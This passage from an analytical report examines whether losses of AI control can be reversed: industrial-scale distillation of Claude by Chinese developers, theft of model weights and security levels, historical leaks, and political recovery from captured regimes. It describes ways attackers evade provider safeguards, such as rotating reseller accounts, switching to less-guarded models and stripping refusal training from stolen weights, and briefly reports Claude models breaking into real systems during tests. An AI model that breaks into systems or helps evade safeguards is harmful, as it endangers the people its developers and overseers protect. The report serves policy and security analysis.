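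An owner can recognize distillation by its pattern, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on an ordinary request for careful data analysis. The owner can then close the accounts or make the answers less useful, for instance by showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. But it can't retrieve answers that others have already saved, or remove what a student model has learned from them. If the student model's developers publish its weights, anyone can keep a copy.

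### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting answers from the company's Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than one percent.

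Two months later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum on April 23 that accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes the memorandum's commitments: the government would share information with AI companies, help them develop defenses, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

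The campaigns continued. On June 10, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to extract Claude responses between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, Anthropic named more developers and published larger counts.

| Developer | Exchanges counted in February | Exchanges counted in September |
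|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the February disclosure gave no dates for its counts. Even so, DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so public exposure evidently did not stop the company.

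Detection times varied, and Anthropic disclosed them only in part. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It reported the Alibaba campaign seven weeks after the first day in its count and five days after the last, when the operators already had 28.8 million exchanges. For DeepSeek the delay may have been much longer. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) dates DeepSeek's campaigns against American developers to late 2024 or earlier, more than a year before Anthropic's disclosure. The advisory's dates aren't entirely reliable, though, because it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of that year.

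Closing accounts slowed the campaigns less than one might expect, because the developers bought access from resellers who ran thousands of accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. To cut off a buyer like that, Anthropic has to find the vendor's source, since closing the buyer's own accounts wouldn't stop the purchases.

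Anthropic therefore began to trace accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning them one by one. It required some suspicious users to prove their identity and built software to detect distillation attempts. Safeguards on the model itself had some success. Zhipu's researchers tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A gatekeeper's protection thus depends partly on how well other companies guard similar models. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also report that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable despite its safeguards.

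The US government was slower to act, and Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. But in late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers under pressure as the US government restricted their use of chips and American AI companies clamped down on their other tactics.

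A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these developers and has long lobbied for export controls on chips. The American agencies support Anthropic's general account, but outsiders can't check the counts.

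### How much capability changed hands

The number of exchanges measures how much the developers took, but neither of Anthropic's disclosures measures how much their models improved. In September the company wrote that distillation in its own research delivered "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled student model can help people reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a teacher model that refuses every dangerous question can still pass on much of the general ability that a dangerous project needs.

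Even a small amount of copied output can improve a model. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, a controlled study, reports that a model trained on fewer than 920 examples reasoned notably better than the original model, and even better than versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba was collecting nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so 920 would have taken less than half a minute. Not every exchange is worth keeping, but an owner who needs even a day to notice may be too late to prevent the first gains.

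Several practitioners think the later gains are modest. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from inside Zyphra, an AI company that itself uses distillation, treats collected answers mostly as starting material and credits the larger gains to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *How distillation is used today* reaches a similar view from openly documented models and adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls DeepSeek's use in the February figures quite small, but concedes that nobody knows how much use went unrecorded.

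Distillation and reinforcement learning overlap, which weakens this argument. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which its own models practiced. A developer can therefore use a teacher model at the stage that the practitioners consider most important.

At the other extreme, the NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that puts in so much effort must expect to gain something, but the effort doesn't show how much it gained. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the collected answers, and only the model's developers have both the answers and the rest of the training recipe.

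Even Kratsios, who had every reason to stress the danger, wrote that foreign actors can't replicate the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise concludes that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up and gives it little chance of overtaking. Distillation on this scale shortens the controllers' lead without ending it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of gradual erosion in any nonproliferation regime.

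Copied answers also go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It already had millions of answers from the older model, so it evidently thought new ones were worth more. An owner who cuts off access can't take back the answers already copied, but can keep newer ones from being used to train the student model.

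### Thefts that nobody has discovered

All these cases were detected. A skeptic can object that they make theft look more containable than it is, because thefts that nobody notices aren't counted. Lindner made a similar inference in April, when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could get into Mythos, then China already had.

The objection is correct about the direction of the error. Suppose owners contain 90 percent of the thefts they discover and none of the others. They then contain 45 percent of all thefts if they discover half, and only 18 percent if they discover a fifth, but their published record shows 90 percent in both cases. The discovered cases are also unlikely to be typical, since careless and high-volume thieves are easier to catch.

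Observers have already made this mistake about distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* treated it as somewhat reassuring that Anthropic had not publicly accused any of China's big technology companies, though it acknowledged that they might be distilling anyway. Anthropic then accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had measured. The June letter listed 28.8 million exchanges, and the September report listed 151 million for an overlapping period. The first count therefore left out at least 122 million exchanges, which either came after June 5 or had escaped Anthropic's notice.

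Investigators can sometimes estimate how many thefts remain undiscovered. Suppose a company's monitors find eight thefts in a year, and outsiders independently learn of four, two of which the monitors had also found. The monitors caught half of the outsiders' cases. If they also caught half of all cases, there were about 16 thefts, including about six that neither group found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For thefts, the estimate is probably too low, because thieves who evade the monitors are likely to be better at evading outsiders too.

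Lindner infers more than the evidence supports. The Mythos case shows that getting in was easy for people with the right contact, which makes it more likely that a capable intelligence service also got in but doesn't establish that one did.

Owners can also cut off some stolen access without discovering the theft. If a company replaces all its keys every 30 days, a key stolen at a random moment works for 15 days on average. This fails when the thief has a continuing source, such as a contractor who also receives the new keys. Retiring an old model ends all use of it, authorized or not, unless somebody has copied the weights.

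Records also let an owner search again for incidents it missed. Anthropic did this for a different problem, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An owner can search for stolen access in the same way if it keeps its records long enough and knows what to look for.

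Staying hidden also limits what a thief can do. The Mythos users reportedly gave up the model's most dangerous abilities in order to keep their access. Secrecy limits a distiller less. Someone who spread 1,000 requests a day over 100 accounts would send ten a day from each, about as many as an ordinary customer, and would have 30,000 answers after a month. That is far fewer than in Alibaba's campaign but more than 30 times the number of examples that improved the model in the controlled study. A monitor that looks for unusual volume would probably miss this activity, and the owner could not get the answers back even if it later found out.

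## Stolen model weights: what can still be contained

Measures that cut off stolen access, such as cancelling keys and closing accounts, don't stop someone who has copied the weights from using them. The thief can make many more copies within hours, and if a court ordered the thief to delete them, nobody could confirm that every copy was gone.

Weights have already leaked for models whose makers meant to restrict access. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, states that at least one and arguably two of the most capable models of their time had been "irreversibly leaked".

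So premise 3, that nobody can undo the loss, is true in the sense that the stolen copy can't be recalled. The loss of protection may still be reversible, though, because a thief needs more than the weights to do harm, and the weights lose value as other models improve.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights skips training, the most expensive step. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because many engineers need to know it, and one of them could leak it from memory. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

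A thief with modest resources can afford some computing power. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A server with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold about 1.5 terabytes, so it could run the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a long attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a thief who pays only for the hardware might spend less.

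Using a stolen model on a large scale is much harder. If one eight-chip server can run 50 AI agents at a time, running 10,000 agents requires 200 servers, or 1,600 chips. Computing power therefore limits how widely a thief can use the model more than whether they can use it at all.

The thief also needs serving software, which loads the weights onto the chips and handles requests. Free programs do this for open-weight models, but an unusual architecture may require engineers to adapt those programs. The engineers could also remove the model's safeguards. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

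A thief who wants to keep the advantage also needs secrecy. Any engineer, landlord or customer could reveal the theft, and anyone who receives the weights can pass them on. Secrecy is easier for a government, which can run the model in a classified facility with staff it has already vetted, than for a gang that rents servers and sells access and so has to trust strangers.

Some harms require more than a working model. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2026 Knight Institute essay, someone who wants to make a biological weapon must still obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment and have practical laboratory skill. They might learn the steps from a stolen model, but they would have to get any restricted chemicals elsewhere. Cyberattacks have fewer such obstacles, since the attacker's tools and targets are both computers.

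### What defenders can do after discovery

Once a government knows who has the weights, it can deny the thief chips by refusing export licenses and asking cloud companies to close accounts. The thief can still use any chips they already own. Cloud companies may also struggle to tell a stolen model from an open-weight one, because both run on the same hardware and a thief can disguise the stolen file by altering it slightly.

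Prosecutors can go after a business that sells access to a stolen model, since it has customers and bank accounts. The model's owner can also buy access and compare the answers with its own model's. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, recommends penalizing those who illicitly extract American models' capabilities and sharing more information about threats.

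Likely targets can prepare if they know what a stolen model can do. For example, if a bank knows that attackers have a model that is good at breaking into a certain kind of server, it can disconnect those servers or watch them more closely. This requires the company that lost the weights to disclose the theft promptly, which its lawyers and investors may not want.

Finally, defenders can fix the software flaws the stolen model could find. The owner still has the same model, usually with far more computing power than the thief, and can use it to search the same software for flaws. Software makers can also give the model their private source code, which an outside attacker may not have.

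However, publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai), used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore have to get fixes to users quickly, especially when attackers have a strong model.

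How well each measure works depends on the thief:

| Measure | Criminal gang | Company selling access | State with its own data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips | Little effect if one server is enough | Limits the number of customers | Slows expansion but leaves existing chips running |
| Prosecute resale | Works if police can reach the gang | Can end open sales, except where a government protects the seller | No effect |
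| Warn likely targets | Makes attacks less likely to succeed | Helps against customers who attack | Helps somewhat, but the state can wait or change targets |
| Fix flaws | Blocks attacks on updated systems | Blocks customers' attacks on updated systems | Blocks attacks through those flaws, but the state has spies and other tools |

A state with its own data centers escapes most of this. But it has reasons to keep the model to itself, since a terrorist group that received a copy might leak it or use it against the state. If a rival government steals a model, a regime meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists may therefore still provide most of that protection, while one meant to stay ahead of that government may lose much of its lead.

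If a thief posts the weights online, defenders face all of the model's users at once, as they would after a deliberate release. Only warnings and fixes can then protect people from the stolen model, though prosecuting the thief may deter later thefts.

### How a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model gives its thief an advantage only until anyone can download an equally capable one. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months and the thief takes a two-month-old model, the advantage lasts four months. If the owner takes two months to discover the theft and defenders take another month to respond, their measures can help for only one month.

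The research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models overall on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average gap of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

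The gap in cyber capabilities matters more for the harms discussed here. In mid-2026, AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as the best models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from November 2025. That put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing center, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

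In the latest measurement, from October 16, 2026, Barry found that the newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This doesn't prove the gap widened over the summer, because Barry and AISI used different tests.

The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, using 17 benchmarks. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, and a thief who stole one of those would have a longer advantage. The gap could also grow. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls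 and the crackdown on distillation.

A short gap before an equally capable model is free to download limits both the harm from a theft and the value of central control. Suppose that restricting a model prevents two serious attacks a month during that gap, and that two months after release a thief leaks the weights to everyone the regime meant to exclude.

| Gap to open-weight models | Attacks prevented without a theft | Attacks no longer prevented after the theft |
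|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 8 |
| 24 months | 48 | 44 |

With the six-month gap, the theft does much less damage, but even perfect security would have prevented only 12 attacks. If supporters of central control dismiss theft because open-weight models soon catch up, they have to accept that control over each model lasts only a few months. Critics who consider the theft a disaster have to explain why the regime's lead would otherwise have lasted.

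In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western intelligence agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious actors. But if selected companies used a restricted model to repair their software before the model was stolen, those repairs still protect them.

The regime can also regain its protection without recovering the stolen weights. If the owner closes the security hole before finishing its next model, the regime controls that model from the start, and the stolen one is obsolete within months. This fails if the thief still has access to the network and copies each new model. RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, which is much longer than the measured gap. Throughout that time the regime would have no lead over the thief, and its controllers wouldn't know it.

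### When a stolen model speeds up its thief's research

The advantage from stealing a model may last if the model is good enough at AI research to help the thief build the next one. Suppose a leading developer's model triples the speed of the developer's research, while a rival six months behind has no such help. Each month, the leader makes three months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival makes one, so the lead grows by two months. After half a year, the leader is 18 months ahead. If the rival instead steals the model at the start and has enough chips to use it equally well, it catches up and keeps pace. By the end of that half-year, the theft has deprived the leader of an 18-month lead, up from six months at the start, and the loss is still growing.

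Using a stolen model to develop a successor takes a large number of chips to test new training methods, as well as people who can choose and interpret the experiments. A gang with one server can't do this, so the likely thieves are states and large AI companies. Denying chips is also more useful here than against ordinary misuse, because a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run far fewer experiments. But it has to work before the thief trains a successor. After that, even deleting every copy of the stolen model would not restore the leader's position.

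*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's 2024 report, warns that access to stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. Better methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance. From 2012 to 2023, that requirement halved about every eight months. Methods are also harder to guard than weights because researchers remember them and can reveal them in conversation.

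Even after its weights are stolen, the regime may keep much of its power. It still controls its own models and can deny them to everyone except the thief. It loses its monopoly, perhaps for good, though Buterin would consider two evenly matched developers safer than one without rivals. But according to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a leader that expects a rival to steal its weights has less of a real lead, so it has less room to slow down when its own systems become dangerous.

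### How well developers guard their weights

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from password theft and bribery to a military takeover of the building where the weights are stored. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

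The report set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The size of the weights helps defenders. One measure at level 4 is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it takes about 23 days. The same connection could still send customers around 250,000 words or word fragments every second, because text takes up little space. Anthropic announced an early version of such a limit in May 2025. But an intruder who can hide for years could still finish the copy, so someone also has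 to notice the steady flow of data.

Companies have since made broader commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists protecting model weights among their common elements. But a written policy doesn't show how well a company would withstand an attack. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside estimate, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which would leave them exposed to capable states.

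*The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology) finds that current best practice falls short of level 5 and probably will until after AI research has been automated. If so, developers will be vulnerable to the strongest states just when stolen weights become most valuable. In May, the task force's leaders published a first version of the requirements for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which argues that work has to start now for developers to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

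Centralizing development might improve security, since a single project has fewer systems to protect and could draw on government expertise. But that project would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought couldn't tell which effect would be larger. It thought centralization was more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

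As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to be publicly known. However, many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The NSA's hacking tools, 2016–17

The closest precedent for a leak of dangerous software began on August 13, 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take control of other machines over a network. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

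After learning that its EternalBlue exploit had been stolen, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, on April 14. Anyone who had installed the patch was already protected.

Many people had still not installed the patch on May 12, 59 days after its release, when the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England. A British researcher found a web address in its code that worked as an off switch and stopped most of its spread that day. On June 27, a second worm, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. It also stole passwords, so one unpatched computer could give it access to patched ones on the same network.

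Nobody ever recalled the tools. The patch and the off switch contained much of the harm, but the NSA couldn't make hospitals install updates. The public learned of an earlier loss in 2019, when the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, had used versions of the agency's tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

Stolen weights would in some ways be harder to contain than EternalBlue, which depended on particular flaws and was useless against a machine once it was patched. A thief could use a stolen model to look for new flaws after every patch, including in software the model's owner has never examined. The NSA could tell Microsoft what to fix, but the model's owner would have to search for the flaws the thief might find.

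In other ways, the tools were harder to contain than a stolen model would be. They were small enough to run on any laptop, and the worms copied themselves. A leading model needs expensive hardware, so a thief can't quickly spread it across ordinary office computers. A company whose model is stolen can also use its own copy to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. By contrast, the NSA had chosen not to have the flaw behind EternalBlue fixed.

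### Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet Union's theft of atomic secrets is a better comparison for a state stealing from a central project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing secrets from the British bomb program to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944, and in June 1945 he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The United States tested that design in July and dropped a bomb of the same type on Nagasaki in August.

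The Soviet Union tested a close copy on August 29, 1949. A few weeks earlier, the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Decoded Soviet messages led investigators to Fuchs that autumn, and he confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he had started spying. Other spies stayed hidden much longer. George Koval, who had spied on American plants that made bomb materials, became publicly known only in 2007, after his death.

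The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The country had capable physicists and would have built one anyway, so the theft only hastened the end of the American monopoly. The loss of that monopoly was permanent, because arresting spies could not undo what Soviet scientists had learned.

After the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, other controls that survived or came later helped limit the spread of the bomb. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and today nine countries have them. Alliances and the cost of a weapons program also discouraged governments from building their own.

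Stolen weights would leave less time to respond than the stolen atomic bomb design did. After receiving the design, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Weights are the product of training, which is the expensive step, so a thief with suitable chips could be running the model within days. Stolen research methods are more like the bomb design, because the thief would still have to pay for training.

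AI models also become obsolete faster than nuclear weapons. A bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city, whereas few people would now want to steal a language model from 2023. Advanced chips, the closest AI equivalent of enriched uranium, are much less scarce. Companies buy them in enormous numbers for ordinary business, and a rival state may already have enough to run any model it steals.

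## Capture and abuse that politics has reversed

Politics can reverse the capture or abuse of an AI control regime by changing who gives the orders and what they order. People have often taken back offices that were seized illegitimately, whereas nobody can recall stolen model weights. No one has yet captured a national AI control regime and then lost it, so the evidence has to come from governments, intelligence agencies and earlier controls on technology.

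### How people take power back

Voters can replace a government that has seized or misused a control regime if it holds the election, officials count the votes honestly and the loser leaves. In Zambia, President Edgar Lungu's government had jailed his main rival, Hakainde Hichilema, for four months, but Hichilema beat him in 2021 and Lungu conceded. However, a faction that seizes an AI project a month after an election may have years to secure its position before the next one, and few people choose a president based on how a licensing board behaves.

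Courts can act within days. But somebody has to sue, the judges have to be independent of the officials they are judging, and those officials have to obey, because judges can't enforce rulings by force themselves. Secrecy defeats this remedy, because people who don't know that an agency is reading their mail can't prove it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was listening to them or soon would be.

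A legislature can cut off funding, question officials under oath, repeal a law or remove a leader. To do any of this, its members must be able to meet, and a majority must want to act, which is unlikely when most belong to the leader's party.

Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Refusal works only while rulers need people to carry out their orders, and advanced AI could change that. Each person is also more willing to refuse if they expect others to refuse. Analysts writing for the European Democracy Hub say resistance depends partly on a professional military, broad coalitions of parties and independent leaders in the courts.

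Exposure by insiders or journalists doesn't itself remove anyone from office, but it can end the delay in detecting abuse. For that to happen, someone has to see the evidence, risk passing it on, and find a publisher the government can't silence. A secret AI project with a few hundred employees would have far fewer potential witnesses than an army.

How well pressure from other states works depends on how much the captured state needs or fears them. When Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave, neighboring countries sent troops across the border, and he flew into exile two days later. The Gambia is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal. Other states could not force out a leader of the United States or China this way, and those are the countries most likely to host a leading AI project.

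These means usually work together. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden rates how democratic nearly every country is each year. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* summarizes the institute's study of eight countries that had stopped or reversed a slide toward autocracy. The researchers credited limits on the executive, mass protest, changes of government, international support, and an opposition that united and joined forces with civil society. In a later brief, the institute adds that elections give all these groups a common date to organize around. But eight successes can't show how often the opposition lost under the same conditions.

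### How often countries turn back from autocracy

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, studied failures as well as successes. They define a U-turn as a slide toward autocracy closely followed by, and linked to, a move toward democracy. The framework they build on counts a slide when a country's score falls by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A 2025 journal article reports that 102 slides away from democracy between 1900 and 2023, or 52 percent of the total, were followed by a turn back toward it. Over the last 30 years the share was 73 percent. About 90 percent of these U-turns restored democracy to its earlier level or better.

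These figures include slides in countries that were already autocracies. Among slides that began in democracies, the V-Dem Institute found that 46 percent ended in a U-turn after the democracy had broken down. Only 11 percent stopped before that point, and according to Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, this was typically because the would-be autocrat made serious mistakes, such as mismanaging the economy.

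Most U-turns came within about five years of the start of the decline. That counts against the claim that capture is permanent, but five years is a long time in AI, where a lead may last only months. If recovering a captured regime takes five years on average and entrenchment takes ten, the chance that the capture becomes permanent is one in three, compared with 9 percent if recovery takes one year.

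A licensing board is also a much smaller target than a country. If a faction takes over only the board, the country's courts and legislature still work and may remove the faction far sooner than the national figures suggest. Those figures are a better guide if the faction already controls the government, though they come from a period when every autocrat depended on human staff.

### Why few recoveries last

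In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr accept that countries recover but deny that this proves much. They examined every country that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994. In nearly 90 percent of them, the regained level of democracy lasted less than five years. In Spokane Public Radio's *After backsliding democracy often comes back weaker and more fragile* (2026), Cheeseman described most recoveries as fragile and short-lived.

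One proposed explanation is that even a short authoritarian period leaves behind repressive laws that are hard to repeal. New leaders also inherit the extra powers their predecessors took, and may find them useful.

The two findings are compatible because the researchers checked the countries at different times. If a country's score fell from 0.7 to 0.4, climbed back to 0.7 and slipped to 0.6 three years later, Nord and colleagues would record a successful restoration, while Bianchi and colleagues would record a recovery that didn't last. Bianchi and colleagues apply a strict test, since the country might still be a democracy at 0.6.

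They also studied a narrower group of countries over a shorter period, so multiplying the percentages gives only a rough illustration. If 73 of every 100 slides turned around and a tenth of those recoveries lasted five years, about seven of the 100 would end in a lasting recovery.

For AI control, this suggests that a captured regime might change hands repeatedly. If each period of capture lasts five years on average and each recovery lasts four, the public has the protection it wanted only 44 percent of the time. If recoveries last 20 years, the share rises to 80 percent. Failure isn't permanent in either case, but in the first the public spends more than half the time under a captured regime.

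### South Korea's martial law, 2024

V-Dem counts South Korea among its eight recoveries for an earlier episode. But shortly before 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. His decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the press under military control. Soldiers flew to the parliament building in helicopters and police blocked its gates, so some members climbed the fence to get in.

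Shortly after 1 a.m., all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift it if a majority of the 300 members demand it, and Yoon did so about three and a half hours later. The public had known about martial law immediately because Yoon announced it himself, and it ended about six hours after that. Removing him took longer. Parliament impeached him on December 14, the Constitutional Court dismissed him on April 4, 2025, and voters elected an opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, in June.

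The vote was unanimous, but if 40 fewer members had reached the chamber, they would not have had a majority. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out, which his troops did not do. The Constitutional Court gave credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Prosecutors later alleged that Yoon had begun preparing more than a year earlier. If so, the plan stayed hidden for over a year, although some opposition politicians had publicly warned of one months before he acted. A more patient president might have used that time to choose commanders who would obey.

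### American intelligence abuses, 1945–2015

Secret abuse takes much longer to discover. From 1956 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a program to infiltrate and disrupt political groups and discredit their leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr. This was abuse rather than capture, because the FBI's lawful chiefs were using powers meant for catching spies and criminals against domestic critics.

In March 1971, almost three years after King's death, burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers and members of Congress. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended the program within two months. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists at home, and the Senate set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church. His committee found that the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors had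 been collecting international telegrams in bulk since 1945.

Congress then created permanent committees to oversee the agencies. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the agencies to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to bypass that court.

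| Program | Began | Public learned of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA collection of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | Ended in 1975 |
| FBI's COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | Ended in 1971 |
| NSA wiretapping without court orders | 2001 | 2005 | Moved under the court in 2007; Congress authorized much of it in 2008 |
| NSA bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | 2006 from press reports, 2013 from leaked documents | Ended in 2015 |

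The older programs stayed secret for 15 and 30 years but ended within months of exposure. The later ones were exposed sooner, after four to twelve years, but took two years or more to end or change. Four programs are too few to show that the reforms caused these differences. Leaks to journalists exposed both later programs, and the documents about the phone records came from Edward Snowden, a contractor. Some members of the new oversight committees had known about these programs, but secrecy rules kept them from telling the public.

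With the 2008 law, Congress restored legal supervision partly by permitting what the agencies had been doing without permission, so the practice continued legally. Supporters could call this a repair because judges now reviewed the program's rules, while critics could reply that the agencies had won. Even with this review, the FBI improperly searched data gathered under the law more than 278,000 times, according to a court opinion the government released in 2023.

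### Export controls on encryption, 1991–2000

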